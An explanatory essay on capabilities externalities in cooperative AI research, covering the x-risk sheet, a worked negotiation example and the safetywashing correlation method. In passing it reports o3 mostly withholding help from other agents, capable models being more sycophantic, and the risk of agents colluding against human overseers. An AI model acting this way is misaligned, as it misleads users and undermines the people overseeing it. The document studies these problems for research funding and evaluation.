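# Assessing the capabilities externalities of cooperative AI research projects

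## What is a capabilities externality, and why does it matter for cooperation research?

A capabilities externality is an increase in the general abilities of AI systems that occurs as a side effect of safety research. For example, a team that trains a language model to be more honest or better at settling disputes may also make it better at mathematics and planning. People who worry about the risks of more capable AI want to know how large this side effect is before they fund or start a project. It is hard to estimate in cooperative AI because the skills under study resemble general intelligence.

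Cooperative AI research tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's founding agenda. Cooperation is possible wherever the parties' interests do not wholly conflict, but the problems are harder when those interests partly agree and partly clash, because trust and deception then matter. The field takes each party's aims as given and mostly studies what happens when several owners with different aims each use a machine to deal with the others. Getting a machine to pursue its owner's aims is the separate problem of alignment.

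Dafoe and colleagues sort the relevant skills into four groups, and self-driving cars illustrate all of them. Understanding others includes judging whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes reading a police officer's wave, or warning the vehicles behind about debris on the road. Commitment matters when one car needs to cross several busy lanes and another would make room, but only if the first can credibly commit to keep moving rather than stay in the gap. Institutions are the rules and systems that drivers operate under, such as a congestion charge that leaves everyone better off.

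### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds cooperative AI research, asks applicants to distinguish having a cooperative skill from using it. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* describes a cooperative capability as something a system can do, whereas a cooperative propensity, or disposition, is something a system tends to do. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives attachment to a particular idea of fairness as an example of a propensity. It also includes spite, because some propensities make conflict more likely.

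*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows that a capable model can still cooperate poorly. Ten copies of one language model played a twenty-round game. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A public directory showed who had what. Agents could send information without penalty and keep their own copy, and their instructions told them to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request and OpenAI's o3 only had to request information and submit finished tasks, o3 reached 94.9% of the output of perfect play. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, output fell to 15.2%.

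So o3 could play the game but mostly did not help. The 15.2% figure does not distinguish outright refusal from late or false answers, but none of these is caused by an inability to ask for information or complete a task.

Pressure from a user can open a similar gap. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) asked models to help with local disputes, such as those over a bike lane or where to put a shelter. Two Claude models scored at or near the maximum when asked for a fair compromise. The study also asked seven models for open, honest advocacy, and then for the sharpest possible framing with the caveats kept brief. They scored an average of 1.67 points lower on the second request for preserving other people's objections, on a five-point scale. This was a pilot with ten invented scenarios and a language model as the main judge, so the size of the drop is less reliable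 than its direction.

### Model A, model B and model C

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defined capabilities externalities in a guide to analysing existential risk from AI, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper's examples of general capabilities are accuracy on typical tasks, skill at making sequences of decisions in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. The word "typical" is needed because, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats another when averaged over every mathematically definable problem. General ability therefore has to mean ability across the kinds of problem that people meet in practice.

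Their central comparison involves three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B achieves the better safety score and is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C achieves it too, but is more capable all round. The extra general capability in model C is the externality. Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow:

| Model | Safety score | General capability score | Safety divided by capability |
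|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| B (safer only) | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| C (safer and more capable) | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |

B and C look equally good if we consider only the safety column. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report both columns and to improve the balance between them, which they also loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. The two scores share no unit, so the ratio depends on where each scale starts. If a model guessing at random would get 20 on the safety test and we count safety from there, A has a ratio of 30 to 50 and C a ratio of 40 to 60. C now appears to improve the balance, though neither model has changed. B is better than A on any scale, which is a good practical reason to prefer results like B's, whatever one's view about risk.

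The worry about model C rests on the claim that greater capability can either improve or reduce safety. A more intelligent model can avoid mistakes that a weaker one would make and help people reach wiser decisions. It can also do more damage, either through its own actions or because someone malicious uses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on an old distinction in moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent may be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. Model C's safety score and capability both went up, but because capability has mixed effects on safety, they conclude that the overall effect on safety is unclear. They do not call capability bad, and they expect humanity to need it eventually.

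The paper therefore advises researchers to improve safety by more than capability, which leaves room for some externality. It also gives the stricter advice to avoid externalities as far as possible, on the grounds that safety research should deliver safety that would not have arrived by default. The paper includes a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, to help researchers argue their case.

Some researchers object that certain long-term safety problems only become visible in more capable systems, so safety work has to build those systems first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require more capable systems, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use what it produces. This answer is persuasive as long as others are advancing capabilities, as they plainly were in 2022. But if the rest of the field will produce the same capabilities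 regardless, a small externality from a safety project may change very little.

### Where the idea comes from

The advice draws on an older proposal about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that bans on a commercially attractive technology will probably be breached, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies are developed, and sometimes in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many independent powers have the means of attack. He considered developments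 that help attack and defence equally to be broadly neutral for security.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom when they write of improving safety "differentially", but they apply the idea to properties of a single model, whereas Bostrom was comparing whole technologies. Different laboratories can develop separate technologies, such as a vaccine and a weapon, at different speeds, but a single training run can change both a model's safety and its capabilities. Differential progress in this narrower sense means advancing a beneficial property faster than the properties that carry risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since adopted it as a funding aim for cooperative intelligence.

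The principle alone does not settle which technologies to promote and which to slow. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, despite its dangers, because it could help against so many other threats. Someone who still holds that view can fully accept differential progress without being alarmed by model C.

### Why cooperation research is a hard case

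For some safety problems, researchers can get close to model B. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the running example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs or events unlike any it has previously encountered. Image classifiers with higher accuracy tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection with little or no gain in accuracy.

Cooperation research offers fewer such openings. An agent that negotiates well has to work out what the other side wants, plan several moves ahead and compare possible deals, and one that keeps a joint plan on track has to predict what its partners will do. These abilities are also useful for running a business, writing software with colleagues or winning a lawsuit, and the 2022 definition of general capabilities already includes reasoning and sequential decision-making. Hendrycks and Mazeika list cooperative AI as a safety problem, but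 they add that work on making agents better at positive-sum games, where everyone can gain, should respect the constraints on externalities.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training a model on strategic games can improve its general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, play three games against itself: noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation game. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, the model's average score on eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

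That is a large side effect, but it is weaker evidence about cooperation than it first appears. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and as Dafoe and colleagues point out, two-player games of this kind give no chance to learn to cooperate. Most of the gain also doesn't seem to come from the negotiation game, since poker alone took the model to 43.4% and the other two games together added about one point. In *Stratagem* (2026), which continues this line of work, a model that practised only negotiation did worse on six of nine benchmarks than one that practised all the games. *MARSHAL* (2025) is more relevant because its training mixed competitive games with cooperative ones. The model trained on the full mix beat the original Qwen3-4B by an average of 3.51% on mathematics and question-answering benchmarks when it worked inside multi-agent systems, but the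 mix makes it difficult to attribute the gain to the cooperative games in particular.

Studying propensities seems the natural way to avoid capabilities externalities. A project that gets o3 to share information it already holds doesn't have to teach it anything new. Hendrycks and Mazeika lean towards this approach when they imagine that advanced research might produce agents that help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals.

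But propensity and capability can't be cleanly separated either. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants against agents that cooperate with everyone, because others will exploit them and few people would deploy them. It wants agents that cooperate but still do well among exploiters. Such agents must be good at judging whom to trust, which is a capability. A change in disposition alone can also make a multi-agent product more useful, even if no single model in it becomes more capable, because a group of agents that shares information finishes more tasks.

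Cooperativeness is also hard to measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, observes that simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma are easy to score but provide little evidence about behaviour in real settings, while in complex scenarios it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. A project may therefore report a better cooperation score when much of the improvement was in reasoning.

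### Two directions of influence

Whether general progress improves cooperation is a separate question from whether cooperation research speeds general progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of influence in both directions for AI safety more broadly. Broad pretraining, which is meant to make models more accurate, also makes them more robust. A better internal model of the world makes an agent more capable and may also make it less likely to cause unintended harm. In the other direction, researchers who train models on human preferences to improve safety can end up with more capable models, because users prefer smarter ones. Work on truthfulness can also increase capabilities, since one way to reduce a model's false statements is to increase its knowledge.

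Evidence about whether general progress improves cooperation does not settle whether cooperation research improves general capabilities. If cooperation scores rose with every new generation of models, general progress would be improving cooperation, but training models to keep their promises might still not improve their physics. Cooperation scores might instead bear no relation to general ability, because some very capable models withhold help, as o3 did. Even then, training in negotiation could improve a model's planning and arithmetic, much as poker did for Qwen.

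The two questions also matter to a funder for different reasons. If general progress improves cooperation, a project may be unnecessary because the improvement will come without it. If cooperation research speeds general progress, the funder must weigh that downside against the project's benefit. A proposal can have one of these problems, both, or neither.

Comparing many existing models can help show whether general progress improves cooperation, but measuring a project's externality calls for comparing the same model with and without the project's method. Even that comparison captures only part of the externality, because other developers can use a published method or training environment for purposes unrelated to cooperation.

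## What does a written externality analysis ask?

A before-and-after measurement needs a finished model. There isn't one at the proposal stage, so researchers and funders have to reason about side effects in writing. The x-risk sheet, which Hendrycks and Mazeika attached to their 2022 guide, structures that reasoning into fifteen items. The first eight concern how the work might make advanced AI safer, items 9 to 14 cover the safety-capabilities balance, and the last leaves room for clarifications. Of the six items on the balance, two require a written answer and four are checkboxes.

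### The six questions

In Question 9, researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. As a simple approach, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest arguing that the work improves safety, then that it has no appreciable externality. They also invite researchers to anticipate objections or to say what would change their minds. Because the question is comparative, even a well-written account of the safety benefits is incomplete if it doesn't address capabilities.

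For question 10, called red teaming, researchers argue against their own project by naming a way it could hasten either general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. One of the guide's example sheets covers a method for finding hidden triggers that attackers plant in neural networks. The drawback listed is that reliable detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so put it into weapons. No model becomes more capable in that scenario, so a serious answer to question 10 need not describe a capabilities externality.

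Question 11 is whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study. A safety project that raised accuracy in ordinary image classification would get a tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as some, but not decisive, evidence against the project. A blank box is only mildly reassuring, since a task nobody has studied before can still teach a model general skills.

Question 12 covers goals rather than tasks. It lists nineteen, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness, sequential decision making and recursive self-improvement, and adds "or similar capabilities". A project gets a tick if it improves any of them or makes research towards them easier. The tick therefore shows that the project could increase general capabilities, but not by how much.

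For question 13, the researcher considers whether general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts the skill in humans. Hendrycks and Mazeika define general cognitive ability as the ability to solve arbitrary abstract problems that need no expertise. Humans are the general intelligences we already have, so a skill that clever people nearly always possess may also come with more capable models. But a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in humans. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and do nothing else. A "yes" is also much stronger evidence that general progress would improve the skill than that training the skill would speed general progress.

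Question 14 targets projects like model C, which became safer and more capable together. A researcher ticks the box if the work advances safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of advancing them. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as a sign of a relatively large externality.

The sheet assigns no weights to its four boxes and has no total score or pass mark. Hendrycks and Mazeika also caution that no single answer determines whether a project reduces existential risk.

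### Adversarial training, and a less tidy case

The guide includes five completed sheets, two of them for papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write. The clearest concerns adversarial training, a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it slightly. To counter this, an algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. The hoped-for safety benefit is indirect. A future AI might pursue a learned stand-in for human values, and it would exploit any flaw in that stand-in much as an attacker would.

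In answer to question 9, they say that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive. The balance improves because the method increases safety while reducing capability. Under red teaming, they concede that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They still leave all four boxes blank, arguing that this was a one-off gain with limited potential and came from other people's work.

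The accuracy loss that makes this sheet so good is also adversarial training's main practical weakness. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick item 8, earlier in the questionnaire, which covers whether the approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. They note that most image classifiers in use do without adversarial training because of its drawbacks. Cooperation research can have the same problem. For example, the indiscriminately cooperative agents that the Cooperative AI Foundation warns against could do well on questions 9 to 14.

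A sheet for one of their own papers shows how much judgement can go into leaving a box unticked. The paper introduced 25 text adventure games in which the researchers had labelled actions as moral or immoral. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, they modified a software library so that the language model GPT-2 produced text more efficiently, and they admit that this contributes to general capabilities research. Efficiency is one of the nineteen goals in question 12, but they left the box unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups and the marginal effect was low. That is a sensible argument about what would have happened anyway, but the question doesn't mention it, so someone reading the question literally would have ticked the box.

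### Cooperative AI as it looked in 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated twelve safety problems, giving each up to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cooperative AI received three points each for importance and neglectedness, and one for tractability. The only other problem with the same ratings was building AI systems that can do moral philosophy. They described the ratings as rough and likely to change.

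A companion forum post from 2022, which Hendrycks co-wrote, gives the reasons. It groups cooperative AI with cyberdefence and better decision-making by political leaders, and describes cooperative AI as the most directly aimed of the three at existential risk. Few researchers were working on cooperative AI at the time, and it scored low on tractability because meaningful research on several agents making sequences of decisions was hard. That reason is weaker now because researchers can use existing language models as the agents, as the 2026 experiment by Yadav and colleagues illustrates. Experiments have become easier to run, but the failures they uncover may still be hard to fix.

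The post treats the two directions of influence separately. General progress is unlikely to deliver cooperation. Agents that plan over long periods may have more reason to cooperate, but people had to work hard for their cooperative habits, and powerful people often prefer to dominate. On the externality itself, the post warns that some research strategies would simply make agents better at playing games, including cooperative ones. A less naive strategy, in its view, is to build in a disposition to cooperate, which should make externalities "easier to avoid". It separately warns against methods that would also help agents collude.

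The advice is plausible, but it is supported only by a short argument, with no experiment. It is also harder to follow for more ambitious projects. The helpful agents that Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine would have to work in arbitrary real-world environments, so they would need enough general capability to recognise, in an unfamiliar setting, who needs help and what would help them.

### Filling in the sheet for a negotiation project

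Suppose a team wants to train a language model to negotiate using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Two agents bargain over a set of items in at most ten messages, and each knows only its own valuation of the items. Their score is the combined value of the final deal, or zero if they don't reach one. The team hopes fewer negotiations will fail when a deal would have suited both sides.

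The project is invented, and so are the two assessors in the table. Both are honest and both have read the same proposal.

| Question | Sympathetic assessor | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Why does safety gain more? | Fewer failed talks mean less conflict, and the agents practise only bargaining | The proposal gives no reason to think the general gain is smaller |
| 10. How could it hasten capabilities or risk? | Companies could reuse the training environment for commercial negotiators | They could, and the agents may also become better planners |
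| 11. Is this a usual capabilities task? | No, preventing conflict is a safety task | Yes, it is reinforcement learning in a game |
| 12. Does it advance general goals? | Yes | Yes |
| 13. Does human aptitude predict the skill? | No, willingness to compromise is a matter of character | Yes, good negotiators reason well |
| 14. Does safety come through capabilities? | No, the agents learn to look for joint gains | Yes, they reach more deals because they plan better |

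The sympathetic assessor ticks one box and the sceptic ticks four.

They agree only on question 12, where the answer is clearly yes, because bargaining over ten messages is sequential decision making and a good bargainer plans. Most multi-agent learning involves both, since the agents act over time and affect one another. A project on sharing a fishery or merging in traffic would get the same answer, so question 12 can't help a funder choose among these projects. The team would tell the funder more by writing down which of the nineteen goals the project advances and whether it expects the improvement to carry over to tasks without a negotiating partner.

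Red teaming also produces a fairly clear answer. A company might want the training environment, and the sceptic's worry about planning has some support, since Liu and colleagues found that practice at simple games improved a small model's mathematics. It is still unclear how much weight to give these possibilities.

The disagreement over question 11 is about how to describe the project. It can accurately be described as "preventing conflict", which sounds like safety work, or as "learning to score well in a game", which sounds like capabilities work. The sceptic has the better case, because Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest reward in Atari video games as a measure of general capability, so they regard learning to play games as ordinary capabilities research.

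The evidence for question 13 is thin and doesn't quite fit. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found more intelligent people to be more cooperative, but willingness to cooperate is different from skill at bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a very strong correlation (0.93) between language models' negotiating ability and their results on MMLU, a broad test of general performance, but the question concerns people. The study's negotiation score also depended largely on how far a model moved the price in its own favour, whereas the invented project rewards the value of the deal to both sides. The sheet also sets no threshold for when aptitude "highly" predicts a skill.

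The answer to Question 14 depends on why the trained agents would reach more deals, which nobody can know yet. They might construct cleverer offers, or they might reveal their priorities early and honestly, and the proposal is compatible with either explanation.

The team could follow the 2022 advice and redesign the project to start with a model that already bargains well, training it only to be honest about its priorities and to keep its promises. It could then leave the boxes for questions 11 and 14 blank with more justification. A strict assessor might still tick question 12, because helpfulness is on the list.

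### How much the answers are worth

The people who fill in the sheet usually want the project to go ahead. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work in terms that appeal to safety funders. *Project Proposal*, an online forum post, says that many safety researchers believe they needn't think much about their effect on capabilities. It mostly agrees, but suggests that "motivated reasoning" may partly explain the belief, since researchers want to carry on with their work and might do so even after seeing a strong case against it.

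Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples do little to guard against this. They chose papers that they thought reduced risk, so all five sheets are unsurprisingly favourable, and readers have no example of a sheet that counts against a project. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, they answered "N/A" to the red-teaming question, which was meant to make researchers look for drawbacks in work they approve of.

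Another problem is that the ticks are unweighted. In question 12, a project that helps models use the internet gets the same tick as one that helps them improve themselves recursively, and a tiny effect gets the same tick as a huge one. An assessor can explain these differences in writing, but a funder with forty proposals may be tempted to count ticks, and the count would be close to meaningless.

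Ren and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that even sincere verbal arguments are poor guides to measured results. They gave persuasive arguments for and against several areas of safety research, then calculated how closely models' scores on safety tests correlated with their general capabilities. The arguments about robustness to attack are typical. One is that resisting poison doesn't make a person cleverer, so resisting rare attacks may not make a model cleverer either. The opposing argument is that a robust model copes with harder and stranger cases, and that kind of generalisation seems to be the essence of intelligence.

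Each argument was right about one test and wrong about another. The correlation between test scores and ordinary accuracy was 97.9% on natural photographs that classifiers find difficult and −41.8% on images that an attack algorithm had altered. Nobody could have predicted from the arguments alone which test would give which result.

This criticism carries more weight because Hendrycks and Mazeika both helped write the 2024 paper. The paper describes their 2022 guide as a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis and calls for measurement instead of intuitive argument.

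Still, the study is not a direct test of the x-risk sheet. Hendrycks wrote the opposing arguments himself, under headings that call them "dubious", and nobody asked a group of assessors to make predictions and then counted the mistakes. The results show that a clever person can argue either side, which is good reason for suspicion, but they don't measure how often a careful assessor goes wrong. The adversarial training sheet holds up well, since it concerned attacks by an algorithm and its blank boxes fit the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues later reported. But the assessors already knew that the method reduced accuracy, so they weren't relying on argument alone.

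The correlations show whether a safety property tends to accompany general capability, which is close to the subject of question 13, but they provide little evidence about how well researchers can list the ways other people might use their work.

The strongest argument for the questionnaire is that it can be used before any results exist. A funder choosing among proposals has no trained models to compare, and a theoretical project may never produce one. A written analysis can also identify effects that a benchmark would miss. Comparing the agents in the text adventure games would not have revealed the faster software for GPT-2, because the agents' scores would have been the same without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not intend the questionnaire to replace experiments, since they also ask for measurements in their guide.

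A funder can get more out of the sheet by treating the answers as predictions. The negotiation team could write that it expects no improvement on planning tests that involve no partner, and say how large an improvement would change its mind. The team would still be assessing its own work, but others could later check whether it was right.

### Who has used it

Researchers had an early incentive to write this kind of analysis. Organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 in awards for papers that explained their relation to existential risk, according to the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*.

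At least seven papers from June 2022 to March 2024 include a completed x-risk sheet. Hendrycks is an author of four of them: *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *Representation Engineering* (2023), *HarmBench* (2024) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Later examples are hard to find. The true number is probably higher, because the sheets are in appendices, where a search can easily miss them. But there is little evidence that researchers outside the group that devised the sheet came to use it routinely.

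The completed sheets vary widely in how seriously they treat the balance. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which studies how AI systems learn from human feedback, is unusually frank. It concedes that better models of what people want could make leading AI systems more capable and so hasten the risk. It defends itself on the grounds that it mainly demonstrates a problem and doesn't propose a general technique for solving it.

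*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) answers question 9 with a long passage about nations that act as spoilers in international affairs. It concludes that the work promotes safety more than it hinders it, but doesn't estimate either effect. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers in one sentence that the researchers deliberately removed all ideas about AI capabilities from the paper. If so, concern about externalities changed what they published, which most sheets can't show. But readers can't judge how important the removed ideas were, and the answer doesn't address how much safety improved.

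*Representation Engineering* argues in its sheet that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. This is the argument that a project on cooperative dispositions would be most likely to borrow. It is fair for a single model but less convincing for a group of agents, because a change in disposition alone can make the group more useful.

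None of the seven papers is about cooperation among AI agents. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) is a closer case. It introduced a test of cooperation for language models and aimed to motivate rapid improvements in cooperative capabilities, much as earlier benchmarks had done for general capabilities. Its free-form statement on societal impact acknowledges that such work may have harmful side effects, and that nobody yet knows how to build in cooperative capabilities without also risking collusion against human overseers. A statement of this kind can acknowledge side effects without addressing whether agents that became better at the game would also plan better elsewhere.

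## How is correlation with general capability measured, and what can it show?

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace verbal argument with measurement, so they compared existing models. If the more capable models also do better on a safety test, a developer can raise its score just by building a more capable model. The higher score is then poor evidence that anyone has worked on safety, and they call presenting it as safety progress "safetywashing". Their method is a reasonable check for this.

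### From many benchmarks to one score

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so the next step is to normalise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This gives every column an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a score of +1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the group's average on that benchmark.

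Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The list of weights is the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its normalised results, each multiplied by the weight for that benchmark:

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the normalised result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight, and $b$ is the number of benchmarks. The squares of the weights add up to 1.

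This example uses five invented models and two invented benchmarks, one for knowledge and one for mathematics. When there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, each gets a weight of about 0.71. Model P's normalised results are −1.41 for knowledge and −0.92 for mathematics, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−0.92), or about −1.65.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Rank on cooperation test X | Rank on cooperation test Y |
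|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 12 | −1.65 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 50 | 10 | −1.25 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 60 | 20 | −0.25 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 70 | 38 | 1.15 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 80 | 45 | 2.01 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Rank 1 is the weakest model. P is slightly better than Q at mathematics, but Q's lead in knowledge is larger relative to the spread, so Q ranks higher.

The last step compares the capability ranking with the ranking on a safety or cooperation test. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When no models tie, the formula is

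$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. On test X the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring signs. Their squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. On test Y the differences are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, the squares add up to 26, and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage, so test X would have 80%.

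Test X seems to track capability closely, but five models are too few to be sure. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 8 give a correlation with capability of 0.8 or more, so an unrelated test would score that high about once in fifteen tries.

### The 2024 study and its single score

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which have had further training in conversation and following instructions. All had downloadable weights, and they ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The twelve benchmarks covered subjects such as logic, common sense, medicine and mathematics. The first component, which gives each model a single score, captured 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the further training, gave 78.3%. Among base models, the score had a rank correlation of 96.5% with the amount of computation used in training.

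They counted a capabilities correlation below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT correlate at 81.5%. The 40% threshold is a convention, though it is close to the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a sample of 26 independent models. The 26 models used were not independent. Eight came from the Qwen1.5 family, so the real uncertainty is larger.

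The twelve benchmarks are also too easy for current models. Even GPT-4o, which the researchers tested separately in 2024, scored 100% on a test of cause and effect and 95.8% on one of physical common sense. A test that every leading model passes can't rank them, so anyone repeating the study now would need harder benchmarks. The method would still work if scores on those benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together.

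Models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% in a set of recent frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a similar correlation of 0.72 between a test of repairing software and a test of graduate-level science, across 34 models.

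Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates therefore inflates correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, the share fell to 77%, which still indicates a strong common factor.

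Krakauer also suspects that the common factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in long reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024. He acknowledges that the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a change.

The share of variance that the first component captures also depends on which benchmarks are included. It was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks and estimated many missing results. A single score is still a fair summary, but it omits roughly a fifth to a half of the variance between models. A cooperation test might correlate weakly with the overall score and still depend heavily on one ability, such as planning, that the score represents poorly.

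Using principal component analysis rather than a simple average matters much less. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the weights ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46, so averaging the normalised results would have ranked the models almost identically.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that the more capable models did worse. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

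| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
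| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 40% threshold can mislead when correlations are negative, as they are at the bottom of this table. Ren and colleagues describe both MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as having low correlations, which is correct for their purpose, because a developer can't improve either score merely by making a model more capable. But sycophancy's correlation of −66.8% is strong. More capable models in this group were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so waiting for better models would have made the problem worse.

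Ethics benchmarks differ in a way that resembles the distinction between cooperative capabilities and propensities. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which a capable model can do without being inclined to act on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. By analogy, a test of whether a model can identify a fair deal should correlate more strongly with general capability than a test of whether it offers one. Ren and colleagues note the pattern in ethics but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark, and the correlation needs to be measured for each cooperation test too.

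A single correlation for a whole benchmark can also hide differences between its parts. Within ETHICS, the questions on utilitarianism had a correlation of 75.0% and those on duties and exemptions only 38.8%. The contrast is greater in BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. The correlation for these was −37.3%. It was 76.8% for the questions that supply the information, which mainly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes these easier questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that large developers, including Google DeepMind, had reported results on them as evidence of safety.

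### How a metric can hide accuracy

Sometimes a benchmark's questions are fine, but its scoring rule makes the scores depend on capability. The clearest case is in measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 are right. Calibration is useful for safety because it helps people tell when to trust an answer. A weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one if its confidence reflects how often it is wrong.

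A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence a model states and what happens, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If $C$ is the stated confidence and $a_C$ is the proportion of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two terms:

$$\text{Brier score} = E\big[(a_C - C)^2\big] + E\big[a_C(1-a_C)\big]$$

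The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term, called refinement, shrinks as a model's answers become reliably right, however well or badly it judges its own confidence. Three invented models show the effect:

| Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
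| 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The model that is 99% confident is overconfident, but it has a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated model that is 60% confident, because it gets more answers right.

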